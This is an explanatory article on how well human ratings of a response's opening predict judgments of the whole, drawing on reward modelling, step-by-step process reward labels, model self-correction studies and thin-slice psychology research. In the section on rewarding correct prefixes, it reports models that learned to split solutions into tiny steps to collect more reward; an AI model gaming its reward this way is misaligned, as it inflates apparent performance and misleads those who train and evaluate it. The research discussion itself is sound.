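# How reliably do people judge a whole AI response from its beginning?

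## What it means to rate a response from its beginning

Developers of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots, rely on people's judgments of responses to train new models and check finished ones. A rater reads a question and one or more responses, then gives a score or picks the better response. Often the rater sees only part of a response, usually the beginning. If ratings based on the beginning differ from those people would give the whole response, training on them can pass the difference on to the model.

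Ratings come in two main forms, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar different models' answers are, collected both. Annotators scored single responses from 1 to 5 and also marked a strong or weak preference between two responses to the same question, for a total of 31,250 annotations. A record that a rater judged one of two responses better is a preference label. Training takes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the labels. The reward model assigns each response a number r, and its developers adjust it until the numbers reproduce the raters' choices as well as possible under a formula such as

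P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. If response A scores two points higher, its chance is 88 percent. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A habit that raters share, such as rewarding a confident first paragraph, can thus affect responses that no person has read.

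The most obvious reason to show raters only part of a response is to reduce their workload. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for judging long summaries, starts from how much work long texts create for annotators. Other responses are incomplete because the model hit a length limit. In the data behind *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), 258 of 900 answers stopped mid-text for that reason, and annotators labelled them as they stood. Anyone monitoring a response live, with the option of stopping it, also has to judge it before it is finished. *OmniInteract* (2026), a test for voice assistants, gives an AI judge a similar task. When a user interrupts the assistant, the judge scores the words already spoken and does not penalise them for being incomplete. Some developers also choose fragments deliberately, as in two training schemes where people labelled short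 clips of behaviour or single steps of a solution.

### Two questions for the rater

A rater who sees only the opening of a response can judge how good that text is (the visible-text question) or predict how good the whole response will be (the forecast question).

Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine a small child may take, and the response opens by explaining that the dose depends on weight and warning against combining products that contain the same drug. The visible text is excellent, but the quality of the whole response is harder to forecast because the dose has yet to appear, and the forecast depends mainly on how often this model gets doses right. A poor opening can also justify a good forecast, as when a solution to a mathematics problem starts with a mistake that the model nearly always notices and corrects three lines later.

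Researchers sometimes tell raters to judge only the text they can see. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, ran a small human check on 60 pairs of responses, scoring each response from 1 to 5 for relevance and for fluency. The instructions read "Judge only the visible text" and told the rater not to speculate about what might have followed. A cut-off ending was no reason to lower a score, but the relevance score was supposed to reflect any failure of the visible text to satisfy a required part of the prompt. The rater therefore had to decide whether a missing part had been left out or had not come yet. The only rater was one of the paper's authors, so the study provides an example of such instructions but very little evidence of how ordinary raters would handle them.

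The forecast question has a precise counterpart, the expected final score of an opening:

V(opening) = E[score of full response | opening]

The E stands for an average over all the ways the response might continue, weighted by their likelihood. If the response has an 80 percent chance of a final score of 4 and a 20 percent chance of a 1, then V is 3.4. Neither outcome is 3.4, so even a rater who knew V exactly would miss the final score, typically by 1.2 points (the standard deviation).

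V also depends on who or what writes the rest. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a tiny model on a watch or a pair of smart glasses writes the first few words of a response and a large remote model finishes it. When the tiny model wrote whole responses alone, an AI judge gave them an average of 3.72 out of 5 for qualities such as fluency and coherence. When a large model took over after at most eight words, the average was 4.60. The tiny model's output was deterministic, so both sets of responses should have begun with the same words. The large model had to correct 8.4 percent of the openings of up to eight words, and 16.4 percent when the tiny model wrote up to sixteen. An opening's expected final score under one model may therefore not predict its expected final score under another.

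*FrankenReport* (Jiang, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to V in a working system. The software drafts each section of a research report as a quick sketch, and can then improve it by checking sources or by running a much longer search. A trained predictor estimates from the sketch how much quality the extra work would add. Adding this estimate to the sketch's own score gives the expected final score. For the step from sketch to full version, predicted and actual gains correlated at 0.87 for organisation and 0.70 for coherence, but only 0.28 for factual accuracy. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to poor organisation being visible in the sketch, whereas factual gains depend on evidence the system has not yet retrieved.

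That is plausible, though part of the 0.87 comes from how the gain is calculated. The gain is the final score minus the sketch's score, and nearly all the full versions scored close to the maximum for organisation (4.90 out of 5 on average). Most of the variation in the gain therefore came from the sketches, so a predictor could do well just by recognising badly organised ones. The scores were also automated, and a sketch is a rough version of a whole section, whereas an opening is the finished first part of one.

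### Three conditions for an opening to be enough

For a rating of the opening to stand in for a judgment of the whole, three things have to hold:

- The opening resembles the rest of the response.
- The rater reads the opening correctly.
- The whole-response judgment that serves as the standard is itself sound.

A whole-response judgment usually means the rating a person gives when shown the full response, whether or not they read all of it.

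<!-- Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "A whole-response judgment here means the rating or preference a person gives when shown the full response, whether or not that person reads all of it." -->

Resemblance and correct reading combine in a simple way. When the rater has only the opening to go on,

corr(rating, final score) = corr(rating, V) × corr(V, final score)

The first factor measures how well the rater judges the opening, and the second measures how well the opening predicts the final score. If they are 0.8 and 0.7, the rating's correlation with the final score is 0.56. Better raters can raise the first factor, but even perfect raters could not raise the correlation above 0.7.

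Some evidence suggests that people find incomplete responses hard to judge. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of whether models give way when users challenge them, four annotators sorted 48 responses into correct, incorrect and erroneous. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.63 on the 38 complete responses and 0.14 on the ten that a length limit had cut off. Ten responses are very few, and the cutoff may not fully explain the lower agreement. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* compared three AI judges with a human annotator and found that they disagreed on 4–5 percent of answers up to 32 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The figure was 18–19 percent for complete answers of 96 tokens or more and 20–23 percent for cut-off answers, so most of the increase is associated with length.

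Ratings of full responses, the standard for checking ratings of openings, can themselves be flawed. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied blind votes between chatbot answers, some of which were stored and shown all at once instead of gradually. For the same prompt, showing a stored answer all at once lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points, so votes on full responses reflect delivery as well as text. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that annotators often decide before they finish reading. This can make a rating of the opening seem a better substitute for a rating of the full response than it is, since both ratings rest on the same early paragraphs.

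### Ranking responses and catching flaws

How closely a rating of the beginning must match a rating of the whole response depends on what the rating is for. Chance errors mostly cancel out in an average, so someone comparing two models over a thousand responses can tolerate many errors on single responses, but someone looking for a rare, serious flaw can't tolerate that many.

If 20 of 1,000 responses each contain one dangerous mistake, and the mistake is equally likely to fall anywhere in the text, about four of the mistakes will be in the first fifth of a response. Someone who reads only that fifth of each response, and catches every mistake in it, will miss the other sixteen or so unless there are early signs of trouble later in the text. That reader might still rank the 1,000 responses quite well for general quality.

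Averaging also does not correct a blind spot that favours one side. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) asked professional translators to choose between a human and a machine translation of Chinese news. When judging how well isolated sentences conveyed the original, they preferred the machine in 49.5 percent of cases and the human in 41.4 percent, a difference that chance could explain. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the machine in 37.0 percent of cases and the human in 52.0 percent, a statistically significant difference. For example, in one article the machine called an event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only one of those sentences can't notice the inconsistency. Läubli and colleagues drew their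 sentences at random from the articles, so the result applies to fragments in general, not specifically to openings.

### Measuring the match

Psychologists who study short excerpts of behaviour have a standard measure called the slice-whole correlation, which is the correlation across many items between scores for a slice and scores for the full recording. *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses* (Murphy and Hall, 2021) reviews research that uses this measure. The correlation is high when items that score high on the slice also tend to score high on the whole. It doesn't measure differences in level, so slices could score a full point higher than wholes throughout and still correlate perfectly with them.

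The measure is inflated because the fragment is part of the whole, so researchers are partly comparing the fragment with itself. To compute the corrected slice-whole correlation, they first remove the fragment from the whole.

The score of a response's beginning correlates with the score of the whole partly because the whole includes the beginning. Suppose each response is divided into five equal parts, the scores of each part have a variance of 1, and the score of the whole is the sum. If the parts are uncorrelated, the first part's covariance with the whole is 1, which is its own variance, and the variance of the whole is 5. The first part then correlates with the whole at 1/√5, or 0.45, even though its correlation with the other four parts is 0. If every pair of parts correlates at 0.5, the covariance with the whole rises to 3 and the variance of the whole to 15, so the correlation is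 3/√15, or 0.77. The first part's covariance with the sum of the other four is 2, and the variance of that sum is 10, so their correlation is 2/√10, or 0.63.

| Correlation between parts | First part with whole | First part with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

A reported slice-whole correlation of 0.45 could therefore occur even if the opening carries no information about what follows. The uncorrected figure is still appropriate for some purposes, since the opening is part of what the user receives, but measuring how well the opening predicts the unseen part requires the corrected figure.

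One remedy for a weak fragment is to rate several. Murphy and Hall suggest the Spearman–Brown formula for working out how many a researcher needs:

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

k is the number of fragments, and ρ is the average correlation between pairs of them. R is the reliability of their combined score, meaning its expected correlation with the combined score of k other fragments of the same kind. If ρ is 0.5, four fragments give a reliability of 0.80 and nine give 0.90. If ρ is 0.1, it takes 36 fragments to reach 0.80.

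The formula assumes that the fragments are interchangeable. Openings and endings often serve different purposes, so extending an opening by another paragraph may add less than the formula predicts, and less than a paragraph from near the end would. A reliable average of fragment ratings also need not match a judgment of the whole. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) found that averaged segment scores approximated document ratings reasonably well, but its raters scored the segments with the document in view.

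### The state of the direct evidence

A direct test would be to cut a set of AI responses at a chosen point, have one group of people rate the openings and another rate the full responses, and correlate the two sets of ratings. The groups should be separate because someone who has already rated an opening may be influenced by that rating when judging the full response. A third group could rate the remainders, which would provide the corrected figure. A search of machine-learning preprints found no such experiment on AI text responses, though one may exist elsewhere.

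Cheng and colleagues had ten people score short outputs of the kind their tiny models produce. In a separate study, fifteen people compared full responses, preferring the two-model version in 28.0 percent of cases and the large model alone in 22.7 percent, with ties in the rest. The researchers did not test whether the scores in one study were related to the preferences in the other.

The nearest direct test used synthetic speech. In *Evaluating Long-form Text-to-Speech*, Clark, Silen and colleagues (2019) had listeners rate how natural a computer sounded when reading 103 news paragraphs of two to nine sentences. Listeners heard either single sentences or whole paragraphs, and each clip received eight ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The first sentence's rating had a correlation of 0.087 with the paragraph's rating, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.268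 for the last sentence, 0.296 for the average of all the sentences, and 0.345 for the highest-rated sentence. These figures are uncorrected, and each paragraph included the sentences it was compared with.

We can't conclude much from the order of those numbers. With 103 paragraphs, the 95 percent interval around 0.087 runs from about −0.11 to 0.28, so the first sentence may be no worse a guide than the last. When Clark and colleagues looked only at three-sentence paragraphs, the first sentence's rating was the only one that significantly predicted the paragraph's rating. They did not find the same pattern in paragraphs of two or four sentences.

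The low correlations also have causes that may not apply to chatbots. All the synthetic paragraphs came from one voice system, so they probably differed little in quality, and an average of eight ratings per clip is noisy. Murphy and Hall warn that poorly measured slices correlate badly with everything. The system also produced each sentence independently of the one before it, whereas a language model writes each sentence using its earlier text as input. That gives an opening more influence over what follows, so ratings of the opening and the whole could well match more closely for text than for this speech.

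## Two training schemes in which people labelled fragments

Two influential training schemes relied on people's ratings of fragments. In 2017, researchers had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated behaviour, and these comparisons help to show what people judge when they rate a fragment. In 2023, another team had people mark the steps of mathematical solutions in order, stopping at the first mistake. Those labels help to show how far an early flaw determines the quality of the whole.

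### Comparing clips of behaviour

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs for tasks where nobody could write a formula for success, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Raters watched two clips and either chose the one in which better things happened, declared a tie, or said they couldn't tell. The average comparison took three to five seconds.

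The researchers then fitted a reward model that gave a number r̂ to each moment of behaviour, so that the sums over the clips explained the choices:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(Σr̂ over clip 1) / (e^(Σr̂ over clip 1) + e^(Σr̂ over clip 2))

This formula is the same as the previous section's formula for chatbot responses, except that it uses a sum of rewards instead of a single score. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answered at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the probability that a rater prefers a clip with a two-point lead from 88 to 84 percent. Training pushed the program towards behaviour with a high predicted reward, and raters then compared clips of the new behaviour.

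With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Results on Atari video games were more mixed. The program never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert from human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

Summing the rewards relies on the strong assumption that the value of a long stretch of behaviour is the total of the values of its clips. A good moment then adds the same amount wherever it occurs, so there is no primacy or recency effect. If chatbot responses worked this way, a rating of the opening would measure the opening's contribution to the total and give no information about the rest.

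Christiano and colleagues also told raters, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Raters of the video games had to ignore how the program had got into its situation. If the player had already died when the clip began, raters could treat its play as average. In the previous section's terms, Christiano and colleagues asked the visible-text question and tried to exclude the forecast question.

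The fitted reward could still include forecasts. In one test, a computer program always chose the clip with more true reward. After 1,400 of these choices, robots trained on the fitted reward did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to assign reward to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. Human raters sometimes did this too, as in the racing game Enduro, where they tended to reward any progress towards passing another car.

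Single frames worked much worse than clips on the robot tasks, and the team would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. Raters spent much of their time on very short clips working out what was happening, so the team looked for the shortest length at which rating time grew in proportion to clip length. Raters could have the same difficulty with the opening of a response if it is cut too short.

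### Judging a clip by its reward or by its regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubted that people judge a clip only by the reward inside it. They proposed that people judge it by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that anyone could still collect from situation s onwards. When each move has a certain outcome,

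regret(clip) = V*(start) − (Σr over clip + V*(end))

The two theories then predict people's choices as follows:

Summed reward: P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Σr₁ − Σr₂)))

Regret: P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid on which the player loses one point for every move until they reach a goal. Suppose the goal is four moves away. In one clip the player takes two steps towards it, and in the other two steps away.

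| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inside the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best total from the start | −4 | −4 |
| Best total from the end | −2 | −6 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The summed-reward formula treats the clips as equally good and predicts an even split. The regret formula predicts that 98 percent of choices will go to the player who approaches the goal. In another of the paper's examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall, and a second car scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. The first car has the higher reward within the clip because it hasn't hit the wall yet.

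To see which formula fits people better, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Moves usually cost money, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

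The regret formula predicted people's choices better than the summed-reward formula, but both predicted individual choices poorly. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, where lower is better and a coin toss scores 0.69. This means the regret formula typically gave the choices people made a 57 percent chance, compared with 54 percent for summed reward.

A second analysis supports the forecast more directly. Knox and colleagues looked at pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, so that only the van's prospects varied. People still tended to prefer the clip in which those prospects had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, so they were taking into account events that had not yet happened on screen.

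These participants were unusually well prepared to forecast. They had practised on the same map and knew every payoff, and the researchers had dropped those who did badly on a comprehension test. By contrast, someone reading the first paragraph of an answer about tax law may have little idea what the best continuation would be. The choice of formula also mattered less with more data. Both formulas produced near-optimal driving with about 180 or more preferences, but the regret formula did so more often with fewer.

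A rating of an opening can therefore include a forecast of the rest of the response, even if nobody asked for one. Two openings written for the same prompt start from the same point, so a rater who follows the regret formula ranks them by their quality so far plus the quality of the best ending still possible. A developer who treats that ranking as a judgment of the visible text alone will misunderstand it.

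Regret ratings add up correctly if the developer treats them as regret. Suppose the van takes two steps away from the goal and then six steps to reach it. The regrets of the two clips are 4 and 0, which add up to 4, and the trip's eight steps are 4 more than the fewest possible. If the developer instead treats the ratings as the reward within each clip, the steps away from the goal appear to have a lower reward than the steps towards it, although every step has the same reward.

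V* also assumes a perfect continuation, whereas an opening's expected final score depends on what the actual model is likely to write. A perfect writer could rescue almost any opening that contains a mistake by retracting the mistake in the next sentence, but the actual model may not correct it.

Chatbot developers kept the preference formula but mostly stopped using clips. Knox and colleagues point out that the most notable language-model projects used segments of length 1. These projects in effect treated a whole response as one action and had people compare complete responses.

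### Marking steps up to the first error

Mathematical solutions suit fragment labels better than most text does, because each line either follows from the earlier ones or it doesn't. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a version of GPT-4 to write solutions to problems from MATH, a standard set of hard mathematics problems, with one step per line. People gave each step one of three labels:

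- **Positive:** correct, reasonable and a move towards the solution.
- **Neutral:** correct and reasonable, but no progress.
- **Negative:** anything else.

In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. The training data contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Before starting the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 percent of 30 trial questions. They also saw the correct final answer while they worked, so they had more information than someone who sees only the opening of a response.

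The team mostly chose wrong solutions that its current reward model had rated highly, so only 14.2 percent of the labelled solutions ended in the right answer. Even so, 73.1 percent of the labelled steps were correct.

Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and if one of them drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.08. For each test problem, the team generated many solutions and used the reward model to pick one. The chosen solutions were correct on 78.2 percent of 500 problems held back from training.

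A reward model trained only on final answers did worse. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a right solution for 63.8 percent of questions, compared with 72.9 percent for the model trained on steps. The two models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, using its large reward model instead of people to label them. Training on step labels gave better results there too. The reward models read complete solutions in all these tests, so the results show that labels on fragments can train a good judge of whole solutions, but not that anyone could have picked as well from the openings.

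The researchers stopped labelling at the first error for two reasons. This kept the comparison with final-answer training simple, since both methods show that a wrong solution contains a mistake and step labels add only its location. It also saved work, because checking a solution without knowing the answer means looking for its first mistake.

Under this rule, a bad opening is much more informative than a good one. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) considers the simple case in which every step has the same chance of being wrong. If each step has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a 20-step solution has a 36 percent chance of containing no errors. An error in the first five steps reduces that 36 percent to zero, while five correct steps raise it only to 46 percent, because fifteen steps remain. The paper also reports that step-label datasets in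 practice still end at the first error.

Labellers also need to agree on what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) also looks for the first error, but it bases its labels on Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a common test for step scorers, counts a missing justification only if it affects whether the solution is valid. The two conventions therefore place the first error differently when a step is true but unexplained. The computer check can also be too strict. In one of the paper's examples, a mathematically sound step gets an error label because its Lean version names a theorem in a form that the software rejects.

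### When a model can repair its mistakes

A proof is invalid if its author leaves even one unjustified step uncorrected, whatever comes after it. The final answer can still be right after a bad step if the author later corrects the mistake or a second mistake happens to cancel it.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) removes this problem by assuming that a solution reaches the right answer if and only if every step in it is correct. It follows that a step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it. This works tolerably for a model that never revises its earlier steps. But if a model can write "wait, that's wrong", almost any mistake appears in some solution that later fixes it, and so counts as correct.

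Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, often go back over their earlier steps. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) collected two sets of solutions that all ended in the right answer. One set contained no mistakes, and the other contained mistakes that the model had later corrected. Three publicly available step scorers judged whether each solution was right. The table gives the share of solutions they judged correctly.

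| Step scorer | Error-free solutions | Self-corrected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

When a scorer gives a mistaken step a low score, that score is correct for the step, but developers make an error when they use it to judge the outcome of the whole response.

Yang and colleagues replaced the stopping rule with two rules for the steps after an error. A step that builds on the mistake is incorrect, and a step that corrects it or starts a new, sound approach is correct. Another AI model applied these rules to produce 1.7 million training samples. The resulting scorer picked a correct solution 81.6 percent of the time when choosing among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, compared with 77.8 percent for the next best scorer.

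Other projects have dropped the assumption that everything after an error is wrong. *VersaPRM* (2025) can label a step as good if it corrects an earlier mistake. *BioPRM* (2026), which covers instructions for biology experiments, labels the steps that contain a violation and doesn't automatically mark the unchanged steps after them as wrong.

### Prefix success probability

Many researchers now ask how likely a model is to reach the right answer from a given point. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, define the quality of step t as

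q_t = P(final answer correct | problem and steps 1 to t)

This prefix success probability is the expected final score of a response given its opening, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. To estimate it, researchers have a model continue from the same point N times. If K of the continuations end in a right answer, the estimate is K/N. A large part of the method's appeal is that no person has to read the steps.

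The estimate is noisy when N is small. If the true probability is 0.5 and N is 16, the standard error is 0.125, so one run could easily produce 6 successes and the next 10. Li and colleagues therefore trained a scorer to output both a probability μ and a concentration κ, which expresses how reliable that probability is. The standard deviation of the scorer's belief is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

With μ = 0.7, a κ of 20 gives a σ of 0.10, and a κ of 2 gives a σ of 0.26. When the scorers chose among 16 solutions, taking this reliability into account raised accuracy over a standard scorer by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model.

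The probability also depends on which model writes the continuations. Yang and colleagues had two models label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions with this method, and the labels matched on only 79 percent of steps. The labels matched less often for longer solutions.

A more basic problem arises when researchers turn the probability back into a label for the step. One common rule calls a step correct if any continuation succeeds. Suppose a step is wrong and the model recovers from it 10 percent of the time. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent, so the wrong step is more likely than not to be labelled correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes having an AI model read each successful continuation and count it as a failure for the step if it succeeded by explicitly revising that step.

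That correction is right for judging whether the step is sound, but it shouldn't be used when forecasting the final answer, because the forecast should account for recoveries.

### How often models recover from early errors

A flawed opening would reveal little about the final answer if models nearly always repaired their early mistakes. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using competition mathematics. They cut a model's reasoning at the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach, and made the model answer from that opening alone. They then compared this answer with the one the model gave after its full reasoning.

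The correctness of the early answer correlated at 0.60 with the correctness of the final answer. When the early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40 percent lower on average. Part of the correlation comes from mixing easy and hard questions, since both answers are more likely to be right on an easy question. However, the accuracy gap also appeared among the hardest questions (43 percent) and the easiest (33 percent).

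The result shows how well the opening predicts the outcome, but since no person rated these openings, it doesn't show how well people would predict it from the opening. A perfect forecaster would do at least as well as the early answer did, because it could use everything in the opening.

Researchers have also planted errors to see whether models catch them. Liao and colleagues took correct conclusions, changed the answer in them by 1 or 10, and gave them to two models as the first step of the models' reasoning. Compared with the unaltered text, the altered text lowered one model's accuracy from 94.8 to 28.5 percent and the other's from 71.4 to 37.0 percent. This is a harsh test, since the planted text is a nearly complete solution that supports a wrong answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some self-correction in every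 model it tested, but all of them except DeepSeek's R1 became meaningfully less accurate when errors entered their reasoning.

Models recover more easily from small errors. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6. Three R1 models still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases on grade-school problems and 41 to 59 percent on harder MATH problems, even though their written reasoning led to a wrong one. On the grade-school problems, they openly corrected the error less than 6 percent of the time. Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7 percent of the grade-school problems and 81.9 percent of the harder ones. Someone reading the R1 models' reasoning would often have seen no sign that the final answer would be right.

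Models correct far fewer of their own mistakes than of planted ones. When Phan and colleagues left the reasoning unaltered, a wrong conclusion in it almost always led to a wrong final answer. Their published shares imply that the final answer was correct in at most 11 percent of such cases. A model's own mistake may come from something it can't do, which would make it harder to correct than a mistake planted in work it can do. The figure also leaves out mistakes that the model fixed before its reasoning ended.

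Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what happens after a model first reaches a possible answer. Across eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems, more than 90 percent of later checks confirmed the existing answer, and mostly fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checking raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percent. But the first possible answer came after roughly 52 to 83 percent of the reasoning text, so the models may have fixed many mistakes before reaching it.

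Correcting one error doesn't guarantee a good result either. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, studied answers about internet technical standards that contained invented facts. In its reasoning, the model had corrected 42 percent of its own false claims when the question was sound and 34 percent when the question contained errors. The answers were still wrong, but the researchers had selected them for being wrong. When the researchers corrected the reasoning, they reversed only 22.5 percent of the wrong outcomes.

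Recovery rates are likely to change as models improve. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes training that directly favours a step that corrects an error over one that continues from it. Weak models have much room to improve, since four small open models in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) solved fewer than 40 percent of problems even when shown where the error was. Most of the evidence comes from open models released in 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current models may recover more often. A rater who learned from one model to distrust responses with early mistakes could therefore judge its successor too harshly.

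### Rewarding the correct prefix

Human step labels now play a smaller part in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Save the Good Prefix* that most current methods for training models to reason reward only the final answer, so a wrong solution gets no credit for a good beginning. They examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88 percent of them. On average, the correct part made up 34 percent of the steps.

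They then tested whether these beginnings were worth keeping. On eight of 30 competition questions, a model had failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. This comparison favours the method, because the model got 32 new tries from each beginning, and some successes might have come from the extra tries alone.

The training method built on this finding uses an automated step scorer to locate the first error. A correct solution earns a reward of 1, and the correct beginning of a wrong solution earns 0.5. The method raised the three tested models' average accuracy on eight problem sets by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points compared with rewarding only final answers.

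In the first version of the method, models learned to earn more reward by splitting their work into many tiny steps, which moved more text ahead of the first error. Liu and colleagues fixed this by withholding the reward from the last part of the correct beginning, a part as long as the question. The solutions became much less fragmented, and accuracy improved.

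## Short excerpts of teachers, doctors and speakers

Psychologists were rating short excerpts of human behaviour long before anyone rated excerpts of AI output. They call an excerpt from a longer recording, usually under five minutes, a thin slice, and use thin slices mostly to save work. Murphy and Hall mention a project by Bensing and colleagues in which two coders each timed how long doctors looked at their patients in about 2,000 consultations, or more than 300 hours of video. If one minute of each consultation would have given the same answer, most of that work was unnecessary. Thin-slice research can therefore test whether an opening resembles the rest, which is the first condition for judging the whole from it, although the most famous thin-slice results concern a different question.

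### Ten-second clips of teachers

In *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) used videos of 13 graduate students teaching university classes of about an hour. They took three silent ten-second clips from each video, one from the first ten minutes, one from the middle and one from the last ten minutes. Nine untrained undergraduates rated the teacher in each clip on 15 qualities, including warmth, confidence and competence. The researchers combined these ratings into one score per teacher and compared it with the ratings that the teacher's own students had given at the end of the semester.

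The correlation was 0.76. Perceived optimism (0.84) and confidence (0.82) predicted the students' ratings best, while perceived honesty (0.32) was one of the weakest predictors. The correlation fell only to 0.74 when the researchers controlled for the teachers' attractiveness, which two other judges had rated from still pictures.

In a second study, Ambady and Rosenthal compared the clip scores of 13 high-school teachers with the principal's ratings of how effective they were. The two correlated at 0.68, although the principal had given every teacher either 4 or 5 out of 5. Ambady and Rosenthal then cut the clips to five seconds and two seconds and showed them to new judges.

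| Length of each of the three clips | University teachers | High-school teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 5 seconds | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 2 seconds | 0.71 | 0.31 |

They found no significant differences between the clip lengths, so a six-second clip of a teacher may be about as informative as a thirty-second one. But with 13 teachers in each group, they could easily have missed a large difference. The 95 percent interval is about 0.36 to 0.92 for the 0.76 and about −0.29 to 0.74 for the 0.31.

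The 0.76 is probably also higher than a developer could expect in practice. Staff at the university's teaching centre had chosen the 13 teachers to cover a fairly wide range of student ratings, and it is easier to tell very good teachers from poor ones than to rank teachers of similar quality. The score also averaged nine judges. Its reliability was 0.85, compared with 0.36 for a typical single judge, which implies that one judge's ratings would have correlated with the students' ratings at about

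0.76 × √(0.36 / 0.85) = 0.49

Ambady and Rosenthal advise pooling judgments. They add that thin slices probably work best for judging interpersonal and emotional qualities, and that judges should see people in the situation the outcome concerns.

The average correlation is lower in a larger body of evidence. In *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1992) combined 38 independent results from 44 studies in which judges saw or heard each person for at most five minutes. The outcomes included whether a speaker was lying, whether a patient was depressed and how proficient a physician was. The average correlation was 0.39. It was 0.33 for exposures of up to 30 seconds and 0.45 for exposures of four to five minutes, but the trend across lengths was not significant. Murphy and Hall point out that this is an imprecise test of length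 because it compares different studies, with different people and outcomes.

Judges who had only transcripts reached an average correlation of 0.26, the lowest for any channel, while those who saw the face and body reached 0.54. The average was 0.31 for detecting lies, the outcome closest to judging whether a statement is true, compared with 0.41 for clinical outcomes and 0.47 for social ones. Neither the channel nor the type of outcome had a statistically significant effect, so these rankings are only suggestive. People judging whether someone is lying are rarely right more than 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

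### Predicting an outcome and representing the whole

In the teaching studies, Ambady and Rosenthal compared ratings of clips with the opinions of students or a principal, and nobody rated a full lesson. Murphy and Hall call this kind of comparison with an outside outcome predictive validity. They distinguish it from representativeness, which is how well a clip matches the other clips or the whole recording.

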